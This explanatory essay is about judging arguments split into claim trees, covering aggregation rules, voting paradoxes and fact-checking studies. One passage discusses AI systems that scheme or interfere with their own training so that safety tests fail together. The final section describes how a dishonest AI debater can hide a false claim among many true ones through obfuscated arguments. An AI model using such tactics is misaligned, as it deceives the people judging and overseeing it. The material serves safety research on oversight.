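Dana can also multiply by her probability for each step. She judges each step assuming the claims beneath it are true, so this doesn't require another assumption of independence. If she gives the upper step a 50% chance because of train fares, the product falls to 26%. That is the chance that her friend's argument holds, but Mill Road could still be cheaper for some other reason.

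Averages do the most harm in long arguments. If 39 out of 40 claims are certainly true and one is certainly false, the average is 97.5%, while the weakest link and the product are both zero. The average is also 97.5% if each of the 40 claims has a 97.5% chance of being true, but then the weakest link is 97.5% and the product is 36%. Someone who saw only the average couldn't tell whether the argument had one fatal error or forty small doubts. Zhang and colleagues suspected in *Averaging Bias* that people who rate whole texts may do something similar to averaging without meaning to.

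Stopping good pieces from compensating for a bad one is harder than it looks. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) gives the example of an AI system asked for the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 World Cup. It reasons that Qatar was the host and that the capital of Qatar is Dubai, so it answers Dubai. The last step follows from the one before, and the whole chain reads well. The paper's scoring rule scores each step on seven qualities and averages the scores, unless the score for logic or for factual support is below 0.5, in which case the step gets the lower of those two. The false step about Dubai would get 0.1 at most. But the rule then averages across steps, so two good steps at 0.9 would raise the chain's score to 0.63. Training a small model with the rule as a reward worked no better than ordinary training.

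### The preface paradox

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who has good grounds for every statement in a book. Readers have found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author admits in the preface that this one must contain some too. These beliefs can't all be true, and Makinson tentatively concludes that each is rational but the whole set isn't. If a book makes 300 independent statements, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that it contains no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

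The same problem arises for anyone who accepts every leaf that seems likely enough and then accepts a root claim that needs all of them to be true. The author can believe what each page says and still doubt a conclusion that depends on every page being right.

How much doubt builds up has a simple limit, which Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, traces back to the logician George Boole. The doubt about a set of claims taken together is never more than the sum of the doubts about each:

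$$1 - P(A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \leq \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - P(A_i)\bigr)$$

This holds whether or not the claims are independent. Dana's doubts about the leaves are 5%, 10% and 40%, which add up to 55%, so the chance that all three are true is at least 45%. It is at most 60%, the probability of the least likely leaf. The product of the three probabilities, 51%, is within this range, but their average, 82%, is above it.

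When claims are combined, the doubts about each one can add up in full. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, it is reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose. The philosopher Henry Kyburg pointed out that if we may combine these beliefs, we end up believing that no ticket will win. Each belief has a one-in-a-million chance of being false. Only one ticket can win, so these chances don't overlap, and they add up to certainty that one of the beliefs is false.

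Makinson compares combining uncertain claims to compressing a photograph, which loses a little quality each time but is tolerable if the original is very sharp. To guarantee a 90% chance that all the leaves of a 40-leaf argument are true, the average doubt per leaf can't exceed 0.25%.

### How mistakes accumulate

Judges often give a plain yes or no, and they make mistakes. Let $a$ be the chance that a judge wrongly rejects a true leaf, and $b$ the chance that a judge wrongly accepts a false one. If mistakes are independent, and setting the steps aside, the weakest-link rule accepts an argument with $n$ leaves with these probabilities:

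$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{all leaves true}) = (1-a)^n$$

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{one leaf false}) = b(1-a)^{n-1}$$

The table uses a judge who wrongly rejects 4% of true leaves and misses 20% of false ones.

| Leaves | Wholly true arguments accepted | Arguments with one false leaf accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 20% |
| 5 | 82% | 17% |
| 26 | 35% | 7% |
| 40 | 20% | 4% |

Judges reject most long true arguments. They also accept false arguments less often as length increases, because a judge who misses the false leaf may still reject a true one by mistake. In every row, a true argument is 4.8 times as likely to be accepted as a false one, so an acceptance is equally good evidence at any length, but a rejection becomes weaker evidence as arguments get longer. With one leaf, judges reject false arguments 20 times as often as true ones. With 40 leaves, they reject 96% of false arguments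 and 80% of true ones, so Dana learns almost nothing from a rejection until she looks at which leaf caused it. Ought's strictest rule likewise accepted few false trees but rejected more than half of the true ones.

Relaxing the rule to allow one rejected leaf out of 40 raises the acceptance rate for true arguments from 20% to 52%, but it also raises the rate for arguments with a false leaf from 4% to 27%.

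Agreement falls in the same way as arguments get longer. Min and colleagues' fact-checkers gave the same label to 96% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies. If disagreements were independent, two people who agreed at that rate would agree on all 26 leaves of an argument only 35% of the time (0.96²⁶). The other 65% of the time, they would disagree about at least one leaf, so at least one of them would reject the argument.

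Real disagreements probably cluster, which would make this figure too low. When Chiang and Lee's freelancers matched a biography to different people, they could disagree about many of its claims at once. In the extreme case, two judges would disagree about every leaf in 4% of arguments and about none in the rest. They would still agree on 96% of leaves, but also on every leaf in 96% of arguments. So readers can't infer from the rate of agreement per claim how often two people would reach the same verdict on a whole argument, unless researchers also report how the disagreements are spread.

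### More judges and shared mistakes

Asking three people about each leaf and taking the majority verdict helps a lot if their mistakes are independent. For the judges in the table, the chance of wrongly rejecting a true leaf falls from 4% to about 0.5%, and the chance of missing a false one falls from 20% to about 10%. The weakest-link rule then accepts 83% of true arguments with 40 leaves, up from 20%. It also accepts 9% of 40-leaf arguments with one false leaf, up from 4%, because fewer of their true leaves are wrongly rejected.

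This benefit is smaller when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose that 10% of false leaves fool everyone and that each judge independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each judge still misses 20% overall, but a majority vote of three judges now misses 13%, and adding more judges can't bring that below 10%.

Automated judges share many mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two programs that return only probabilities and write no text. In the cases where one of these programs, Jev, was most confidently wrong by the standard of human ratings, the language models repeated its wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their mistakes had been independent. For the other program, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these may not be real mistakes, since the human raters may have followed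 conventions that nobody had written down for the models. Still, the overlap suggests that a second opinion from another AI system adds much less information than it seems to. Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the cut-off for "uncertain" with hindsight.

### When majorities contradict themselves

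Voting can go wrong even when every judge reasons correctly. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a court in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
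|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is called the discursive dilemma. In a more extreme example, also from List and Pettit, three workers vote on whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. If each worker doubts a different condition, all three oppose the plan, even though two of the three accept each condition.

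List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. They considered rules that turn individual verdicts on two premises and their conjunction into group verdicts. They required a rule to work for every combination of consistent opinions, give all judges equal weight, and decide each claim only from the votes on that claim, in the same way for every claim. No such rule can always give a verdict on every claim and keep those verdicts logically consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later theorem that drops the requirement of equal weight and adds that the group must accept whatever everyone accepts. The only rules that meet these conditions copy the same person's verdicts every time.

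Groups can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. For example, they can accept a claim only with a very large majority and otherwise give no verdict. With $k$ claims, requiring a majority of more than $(k-1)/k$ rules out contradictions. Fewer than $1/k$ of the judges then reject each accepted claim, so at least one judge accepts them all. Because that judge's verdicts are consistent, the accepted claims are consistent too. For 40 leaves and a root claim, this means a majority of over 97.5%, so the group would often reach no verdict.

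### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

The more practical solution is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, or to vote only on the conclusion. *Democracy and Argument*, by Bovens and Rabinowicz, uses the example of a university department that should give tenure to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. Their model assumes that judges' mistakes are independent. The table applies the model to candidates who have a 50% chance of meeting each standard, so a quarter deserve tenure.

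| Judges | Each judge's accuracy on each premise | Deserving candidates approved, by premises | Deserving candidates approved, by conclusion | Correct decisions, by premises | Correct decisions, by conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 42% | 30% | 71% | 73% |
| 3 | 80% | 80% | 70% | 90% | 89% |
| 101 | 60% | 96% | Under 1% | 98% | 75% |

The bottom row shows how inaccurate a vote on the conclusion can be. A judge who is right about each premise 60% of the time will recognise both strengths of a good candidate only 36% of the time. Most judges therefore vote against every good candidate, and adding judges makes that outcome more certain.

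Voting on the conclusion does slightly better in the top row, where the judges are few and not very accurate. Bovens and Rabinowicz explain that when a candidate fails one standard, judges can reach the right answer by mistake, for example by praising the bad teaching and faulting the good research. But the advantage hardly matters, because a department that rejected every candidate without reading the files would be right 75% of the time, more often than with either vote. Bovens and Rabinowicz also prove that, in their model, voting on the premises is always better for reaching the right answer for the right reasons.

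When different people judge different leaves of a claim tree, as is usual, nobody has seen enough to vote on the root claim, so the verdict has to come from the premises. This also makes the verdict easier to challenge, because a critic can see which leaf to dispute. But List and Pettit note that no claim is permanently a premise. For example, a surveyor who is sure that the Mill Road flat costs more to run may reasonably take that as a reason to doubt the energy certificate. If some people can read the whole argument, it is worth asking them about the root claim too, because a conflict between their verdict and the one derived from the premises suggests that a leaf or a step needs rechecking.

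### Evidence that shares an assumption

The weakest-link rule is wrong for a conclusion that rests on several separate pieces of evidence. If ten neighbours each tell Dana that the Mill Road flat is quiet and one of them is unreliable, the other nine reports still support the conclusion. But if all ten are repeating what the landlord told them, she has little more evidence than if only one had told her.

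Bowkis and colleagues think this could undermine assessments of whether an AI system is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a hidden goal. They imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence against scheming. Each paper may be sound within its stated uncertainty, but all ten may rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If they do, anyone who treats the papers as independent evidence will be far too confident that the system isn't scheming.

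They give no figures, but the effect can be large. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is scheming, and it then passes ten tests. An honest system always passes, and a scheming one has a 50% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, a scheming system would pass all ten with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so the chance that this one is scheming falls to 0.024%.

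Now suppose that the tests share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming system passes them all. If it is right, a scheming system passes each test with probability 4/9. Any single test is exactly as good as before, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.5. But the chance that a scheming system passes all ten is now

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{4}{9}\right)^{10} \approx 0.1003$$

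| Evidence | Chance that the system is scheming |
|---|---|
| No tests | 20% |
| Ten passes, independent tests | 0.024% |
| Ten passes, shared assumption | 2.4% |
| A hundred passes, shared assumption | 2.4% |
| Ten passes with the shared assumption, and one on an independent test | 1.2% |

Treating the tests as independent understates the risk a hundredfold, even though every test was judged correctly. Adding ninety more tests that rely on the same assumption barely changes the risk, while adding one that doesn't rely on it halves the risk.

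Bowkis and colleagues expect such links to be common in research by AI agents, because the agents share training data and methods, and their human reviewers share biases. Reading only a few key papers would make the links easier to track, but the assessment would then depend on who chose the papers. They think proposals such as debate offer little help, because these proposals treat recombining the pieces as simple deduction.

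When several findings in a claim tree share an assumption, the splitter can write it down as a separate claim. Judges can then estimate how likely it is to be wrong and count that doubt once for all the findings that depend on it. Safety engineers have proposed a similar approach using Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that record which uncertainties depend on each other. Neither method helps with an assumption that nobody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a new system that learns to interfere with its own training. Every finding that assumed this was impossible would then fail at the same time.

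## Does splitting make the final verdict more accurate?

Splitting sometimes makes the final verdict more accurate. It tends to help when the text is long or the judge is weak. On single sentences it often changes little, and splitting very finely can make verdicts worse.

Nearly all these results come from automatic checkers, programs that compare a claim with evidence and return a verdict. The tests reveal some problems that would also affect people. If the splitter drops a cause or a search returns the wrong page, a person who sees only the pieces lacks the same information as a program. But the tests can't show whether people find small claims easier to judge, lose concentration after judging many of them, or notice what is missing. In the human comparisons described earlier, splitting usually made people agree more about facts, but it was unclear whether it helped them find more errors.

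### Early results that conflicted

ProgramFC (Pan et al., 2023) breaks a complex claim into smaller questions, looks for evidence on each, and combines the answers with a program. *CREDENCE* cites it as showing that splitting a claim this way is more accurate than checking it all at once.

*QuanTemp* (2024), a collection of real claims about numbers, also found a large benefit from splitting, which improved macro-F1 (a checker's F1 score averaged across the possible labels) by 31.6%. Claims that compare quantities were among the hardest. To check that rents rose faster on Mill Road than on Park Street, for example, a judge has to find two figures before comparing them. But ProgramFC split some claims in this collection so finely that the verdict came out wrong, and left others whole when they needed splitting.

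*MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no benefit from splitting. The researchers combined ten datasets in which people had labelled whether a document supports a claim, usually a sentence written by an AI system. They checked each sentence whole, then split it into atomic claims, typically two to four, and accepted the sentence only if the document supported all of them. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported sentences that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported sentences that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

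| Checker | Whole sentence | Split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 75.6% | +0.3 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | 69.1% | +1.2 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 71.5% | +1.1 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7% | 73.3% | −1.4 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | 64.6% | −1.9 |
| SummaC-CV | 62.1% | 58.8% | −3.3 |

All the checkers except GPT-4 are small programs built for fact-checking. Splitting made checking two to four times as expensive, raising the cost of running GPT-4 on the full test from $107 to $212.

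One example from the paper shows why a good checker may not need the split. A summary states that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the source, the expert disagrees only about labour. Splitting produces a separate, easily rejected claim that experts disagree about the weather. But a careful checker can find the same mistake in the whole sentence.

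These results apply only when the checker already has the right document. The researchers note that splitting may still be needed to find the evidence, because a search for a long sentence can miss pages that cover only part of it.

### Text length and checker strength

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tried to explain why studies disagreed by testing three splitting methods with several checkers on four datasets. Two datasets contain single claims, and two contain longer AI-written answers. The table shows balanced accuracy on WiCE, which has 382 single claims from Wikipedia, and FELM, which has 184 ChatGPT answers that are about twice as long.

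| Texts | Checker | Whole | VeriScore's split | WiCE's split | FActScore's split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting mostly helps weak checkers and harms strong ones. The WiCE results fit this, since AlignScore improved with two of the splits and MiniCheck got worse with all three. On FELM, the splitting method mattered more. GPT-4o-mini gained two points, or roughly four answers, with VeriScore's split, but lost more than seven points with FActScore's, which produced 8.7 claims per answer instead of five.

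The large F1 gains the paper reports for MiniCheck on FELM are misleading. With FActScore's split, F1 rose from 48.1 to 67.5 while balanced accuracy fell slightly. That can happen only if the checker gives one verdict more often without getting better at telling sound answers from unsound ones.

The aggregation rule may have contributed to this. Hu and colleagues gave each small claim a score from 0 to 1 and accepted a text if the harmonic mean of the scores exceeded 0.5. They chose this rule because a single mistake by the checker can change the verdict under the weakest-link rule. A low score pulls a harmonic mean down sharply, but enough high scores can still outweigh it. If seven claims score 0.9 and one scores 0.15, the harmonic mean is 0.55, so the text passes despite a claim whose score almost certainly marks it as unsupported.

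To see what goes wrong in splitting, Hu and colleagues read cases in which the checker was right about the whole text but wrong after splitting. They found four kinds of error:

| Error | What the splitter does |
|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out a main claim, a key detail, or a link such as a cause or contrast |
| Ambiguity | Produces claims with unclear pronouns, names or references |
| Over-decomposition | Repeats information or breaks simple facts into needless fragments |
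| Alteration | Adds or changes information |

GPT-4o then checked a larger set of splits for these errors. FActScore's method over-decomposed more often, and VeriScore's left out more. For example, one text about a Russian fighter jet ended with a sentence listing what the jet's success would depend on. VeriScore dropped that sentence. FActScore kept it but produced a claim beginning "Another factor is", which doesn't identify what the factor affects.

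The researchers recovered some of the lost accuracy by having a model look for these errors in each split and correct them. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, balanced accuracy on FELM rose from 57.9% to 67.0% for FActScore's split, slightly above the 65.3% for checking whole answers. Most other gains were about one point or less. This suggests that much of FActScore's loss on FELM came from errors in the split rather than from splitting itself.

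Hu and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off. Let $A(k)$ be a checker's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$, $k_o$ the complexity of the original and $k_d$ the average complexity of the pieces. Let $e_r$ be the chance that one search misleads the checker, and $E$ the combined chance of an error from splitting or from any of the searches. The change in accuracy is then:

$$\Delta A = A(k_d)(1 - E) - A(k_o)(1 - e_r)$$

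Suppose that $e_r$ is 5% and $E$ is 20%. If a weak checker judges about 65% of whole texts and 90% of pieces correctly, splitting raises the accuracy of its final verdict from about 62% to 72%. If a strong checker judges about 85% of whole texts and 92% of pieces correctly, splitting lowers the accuracy from about 81% to 74%, because simpler claims help it less.

This formula is a useful picture but a poor way to predict results, because Hu and colleagues didn't measure $E$. It also uses accuracy on an average piece in place of accuracy on the whole text, which leaves out how mistakes accumulate across pieces.

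The researchers tested length most directly by joining sentences from Bing Chat's answers into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences. They then told GPT-4o to split each text into a fixed number of claims. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

| Sentences in the text | Checked whole | Best split | Split into nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 93 (two claims) | 85 |
| 5 | 75 | 86 (three or four claims) | 79 |
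| 9 | 62 | 73 (six claims) | 62 |

The best number of claims was never higher than the number of sentences, so checking a long text in chunks of a sentence or more worked better than breaking it into atomic claims. The evidence would be stronger if it used balanced accuracy instead of F1, because F1 can also rise when a checker only changes how often it outputs "supported".

Another test gives only weak evidence that splitting helps. When the researchers lengthened the WiCE claims by adding the sentences before them, splitting went from harmful to slightly helpful. But they kept each claim's original label, so a text could count as supported even if one of the added sentences wasn't. With these labels, balanced accuracy was only 55.5% for checking the whole text and 56.5% for the best split.

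### Matching the split to the checker

*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) suggests that results vary because each checker works best with a different number of facts per claim. Lu and colleagues define a claim's atomicity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts it contains, so one fact gives an atomicity of 0 and four give 2. They merged and split claims from FActScore's biographies to get versions at six levels of atomicity, then measured several checkers' confidence at each level.

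A Llama model with access to search results was most confident about claims containing one fact, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims containing four facts. Confidence is the gap between the probabilities a model gives to "true" and "false". It had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy across the experiments, so the researchers used it to train a program that decides whether to split each claim further.

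Compared with four fixed ways of splitting, the program raised confidence by an average of 0.07 on claims with two or four facts. Accuracy rose by 12 points on claims from PerplexityAI, but not on claims from ChatGPT. On ChatGPT claims with four facts, the program's accuracy with search results was 65%, while the fixed methods scored between 81% and 89%.

A change in how often the checker rejected claims could explain both results. In this test, a merged claim is true only if all its parts are, so most of ChatGPT's four-fact claims are probably false, and a checker can score well on them by rejecting nearly all of them. With one type of prompt, all four fixed methods scored exactly 83.5% on these claims, which suggests they gave almost every claim the same verdict. A program that led the checker to accept more claims would make it less accurate on these claims and more accurate on PerplexityAI's,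 which are more often true.

The experiment also compared the program only with other ways of splitting, so it can't show that splitting is better than checking claims whole. On ChatGPT's claims, confidence rose even as accuracy fell, so relying on confidence can be misleading. People choosing how finely to split an argument for human judges could be misled in the same way if they asked only which version felt easier to judge.

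Magomere and colleagues also trained a splitter to suit its checker, and *CREDENCE* reports that this improved macro-F1 by up to 6.24 points. One recurring problem among the remaining mistakes was that the model left a claim with several parts unsplit, then accepted it on evidence for only one part.

### Giving each piece its own evidence

Akhter and colleagues (2026) propose that splitting helps only if each small claim comes with its own evidence. They tested this on 399 Twitter rumours, split into the 1,169 small claims described earlier. They left out rumours that remained unverified and asked the language model Qwen3-14B whether each of the others was true or false.

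The model's input included the rumour in every version of the test. In some versions, it also included the small claims, each followed by either the same full set of news articles or only the passages annotators had highlighted for that claim. Some versions also included the annotators' verdicts on the small claims.

| What the model received | Macro-F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour and articles, no split | 56.4 | – |
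| Small claims with human verdicts, same articles repeated | 58.7 | +2.3 |
| Small claims with human verdicts, own passages | 62.7 | +6.3 |
| Small claims without verdicts, same articles repeated | 58.1 | +1.7 |
| Small claims without verdicts, own passages | 54.9 | −1.6 |

The 6.3-point gain was statistically significant, but the 2.3-point gain wasn't. With human verdicts and separate passages, the model corrected 2.13 of its original mistakes for each new one it made.

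But the big improvement needed the human verdicts as well as the separate passages. With separate passages but no human verdicts, the model did slightly worse than with no split, although its balanced accuracy was slightly higher. The experiment therefore doesn't show that better evidence is enough. The annotators had also chosen the passages to justify their verdicts, so anyone who could supply such passages would already have done most of the checking.

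Repeating the same evidence did more harm on a larger dataset. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, adding small claims without verdicts lowered macro-F1 from 75.5 to 68.8. On 163 claims about COVID-19, the drop was about one point, which could be due to chance.

The experiment with human verdicts resembles a claim tree in which people judge the leaves and a program combines the results. Even with a human verdict on every leaf, the model's balanced accuracy was only 65.6%, partly because a small claim could remain unverified while the model had to call the whole rumour true or false. Still, the result suggests that the root verdict can be wrong even when people judge the leaves well.

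Akhter and colleagues then replaced the human verdicts with automatic ones, using a smaller test set. With Qwen's verdicts on the small claims, macro-F1 was about 60 when each claim came with its own passages, but 43 when the articles were repeated. With verdicts from a graph neural network, the scores were 58 and 44.

The second checker was worse at judging small claims, with a macro-F1 of 46 compared with Qwen's 57. It labelled 35% of them "unverified", compared with 16% for Qwen. Akhter and colleagues argue that abstaining limited the harm to the final verdict, because a wrong "true" or "false" distorts it more than an "unverified" does. This would explain why the gap between the two checkers was 11 points on small claims but only about one point on whole rumours.

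The evidence for this is thin. It comes from two checkers that differ in many other ways, and the one that abstained more didn't clearly produce better final verdicts. That checker also found only 4% of the false claims, while Qwen found 31%. Letting human judges answer "can't tell" is sensible, but someone has to follow up those answers, or the false claims among them will go unnoticed.

### Splitting the answer or the reference

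A later paper using stronger models, *Think Right, Not More* (2025), found that splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made verdicts worse. Some of the questions concerned side issues, and the model's reasoning drifted towards them. The researchers also had the model produce several lines of reasoning and chose among them. This already covered different aspects of a claim, so splitting added little.

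Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared splitting with whole-answer judging on newer models. Each model received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate as fully, partly or not supported by the reference. Correct but incomplete answers counted as partly supported. Different prompts had the model split the candidate, split the reference, split both, or judge the candidate whole.

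The table shows accuracy on 400 answers per dataset, first for Claude Opus 4.6 and then for GPT-4.1. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA are mostly common misconceptions. In ASQA and QAMPARI, the faulty answers leave out half of what the reference contains.

| What the model splits | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.0%, 96.8% | 85.0%, 72.0% | 99.3%, 99.8% |
| Candidate | 97.5%, 97.8% | 77.8%, 56.5% | 97.5%, 92.8% |
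| Reference | 98.5%, 97.3% | 97.5%, 93.3% | 99.5%, 99.5% |
| Both | 98.0%, 98.0% | 90.0%, 80.3% | 98.3%, 98.8% |

Splitting the candidate answer into claims worked about as well as judging it whole when the mistake was a false statement, but worse when it was an omission. On ASQA, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers after splitting them, because every claim they contained was correct. Splitting the reference answer raised this to 87%, because the model then had a list of what the answer should contain. Splitting the reference answer used about 28% more tokens (the units of text that determine cost) than judging the candidate answer whole.

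The size of this advantage depends on how strict the labels are. A program created the incomplete answers by cutting the reference material in half, and checking against a list detects this kind of omission. When Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand, nine that the program had labelled incomplete seemed acceptable. On the new labels, splitting the candidate was the most accurate method for every model and splitting the reference was the least accurate, though they differed by only a few answers. The models also saw the whole answer each time, so the experiment doesn't test judges who each see only one piece.

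For an argument, the equivalent of splitting the reference is to list what the conclusion requires before reading the case for it. Dana could list every monthly cost of renting a flat, then check whether her friend's argument covers each one. Train fares would be on her list even though they aren't in the claim tree. This works only if her list is good, and for many arguments nobody has a complete reference.

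### Do the pieces help human fact-checkers?

There is some evidence that splitting makes the final verdict more accurate. Hu and colleagues cite QABriefs, a 2020 system by Fan and colleagues that split claims to produce short briefings, which helped crowd workers check facts more accurately. But the briefings gave workers information to use in their own judgement, not finished verdicts on each small claim.

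Finished verdicts on the small claims could help a journalist find the disputed part of a story, or they could just add more to read. Akhter and colleagues leave this question to future work, and the automatic tests above can't settle it. Researchers could test it directly by giving some fact-checkers only the claim and its evidence, and giving others the small claims and their verdicts as well, with a few verdicts deliberately wrong. The results would show whether the verdicts improve accuracy and whether people notice the wrong ones.

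### When splitting pays

Splitting is most likely to improve the verdict when a text is too long to judge reliably at once and someone can find separate evidence for each part. The pieces should be as large as a judge can handle. Dana, for example, might check a surveyor's report on the Mill Road flat one finding at a time, with the relevant photographs beside each one. Splitting "The boiler is old and needs replacing" into four claims would give her more chances to make a mistake without making the question easier.

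Even when a text is short enough to judge whole, splitting it can be worthwhile when searching for evidence. Dana could look up the rent and the energy rating separately, then read everything she found before judging her friend's argument as a whole. That way she can consider how the claims connect, and she doesn't have to combine separate verdicts.

Splitting can also be worthwhile when it doesn't improve accuracy, because it helps locate errors. *MiniCheck* found little benefit from splitting in its tests, but still suggests it for locating errors because its checkers give a verdict without an explanation.

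## What if the one who splits the argument wants to deceive?

A dishonest splitter can mislead careful judges by placing one false claim among so many true ones that nobody finds it. Newer rules for debate reduce this danger for arguments that still hold if a few of their claims are wrong, but the proofs behind those rules assume that people judge the small claims correctly. Recent experiments have tested how well people judge whole debates and whole answers, but not how well they judge small claims chosen by a skilled deceiver.

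A splitter may drop a cause or merge two people into one by accident, as described earlier. One who wants to deceive can make the same mistakes on purpose and keep those that judges miss.

### From a large dispute to one small claim

In debate, a second AI system challenges the one that splits the argument. The splitter defends a claim by breaking it into smaller ones. The challenger singles out one of these as false, and the splitter must defend it by breaking it down again. This continues until the disputed claim is simple enough for a human to judge, and that judgment decides the winner.

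*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer objects that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function line by line and gets the right value. The reviewer then disputes one line, which relies on a library of existing code. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. A person can quickly look up the installed version without reading the rest of the change.

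This works if the honest debater can always find the false branch. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved in 2018 that debate could settle very large problems, but their proof gave both debaters unlimited computing power.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions in which one person argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Unscreened online workers judged these debates poorly, partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. The researchers then accepted only judges who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debaters would still know more than the judge.

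Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules in response.

| Dishonest tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Avoiding precise answers | Debaters state explicit claims and object to particular ones |
| Making true claims that together mislead | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Using an ambiguous word and choosing its meaning later | The opponent can question a copy of the debater, saved when the debater used the word |
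| Returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | Choosing where the debate goes next costs points |

The rule about misleading claims lets the opponent challenge a step as well as a leaf. It would have helped with Ought's tree about the film banned in China, in which every subclaim could be true while the root claim was false. Saving a copy is possible only with AI debaters, so for human debaters the researchers proposed bringing in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement.

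The researchers also had to change the scoring. Suppose an honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest one gives it 99.99%. If the win goes to the debater whose number is closer to the truth, the dishonest one wins 98% of the time. The researchers therefore used a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

### Flaws that neither side can find

One dishonest tactic still worked after all these changes. Barnes and Christiano call it an obfuscated argument. It is long and has a fatal flaw somewhere, but neither debater knows where.

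Suppose a letting agent tells Dana that the floor of the Mill Road flat is sound, and splits this into 200 claims, one for each joist. An experienced surveyor can feel that something is wrong with the floor but can't tell which joist is rotten. The surveyor's best reply is that each joist is probably fine but at least one isn't. Dana has a few joists checked and finds nothing wrong, which is also what she would find if the floor were sound and the surveyor were lying.

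A debater can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw will be. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the debater starts with the answer they have to defend and picks a related smaller claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The claim has to sound like something an honest debater would use. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then repeats the procedure on these new claims. By the end, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

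Logic gives an exact version. To defend a false claim $F$, choose a statement $A$ that nobody can settle, and split $F$ into "$A$" and "$A$ implies $F$". Together they prove $F$. If $A$ is true, the second piece is false, and if $A$ is false, the first piece is false. So exactly one piece is false, but nobody knows which. Either piece can then be split again with the help of another unsettled statement $B$:

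$$X \;\longrightarrow\; \bigl(B \Rightarrow X\bigr), \quad \bigl((B \Rightarrow X) \Rightarrow X\bigr)$$

If $X$ is true, both new pieces are true. If $X$ is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on $B$. After ten rounds of splitting a false $X$, the tree has 1,024 leaves, only one of which is false, and every step is valid. A judge who checks 100 leaves at random has less than a 10% chance of finding the false one.

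Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. A quick test can show that a very large number isn't prime, but finding its factors may be so hard that encryption relies on it. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that the number is prime can claim that it has no factor below some value and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but may not know which. Anyone who could always tell would soon find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range.

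They doubt that this particular trick would defeat a debate. The honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind the quick test, so failing to find a mistake in the dishonest argument is weaker evidence that it is sound. In the physics debates, they found no such difference for the honest debater to point out. They could build obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

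Honest arguments about the same physics looked much like the dishonest ones. Two honest trees had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree drawn, and an error in any one of many claims could have overturned the conclusion. The probabilities the two debaters gave for a leaf differed by at most about four points, for example 100% against 96%. To favour the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable. Few of the judges in the studies described earlier came close to that standard, even on plain facts about a person's life.

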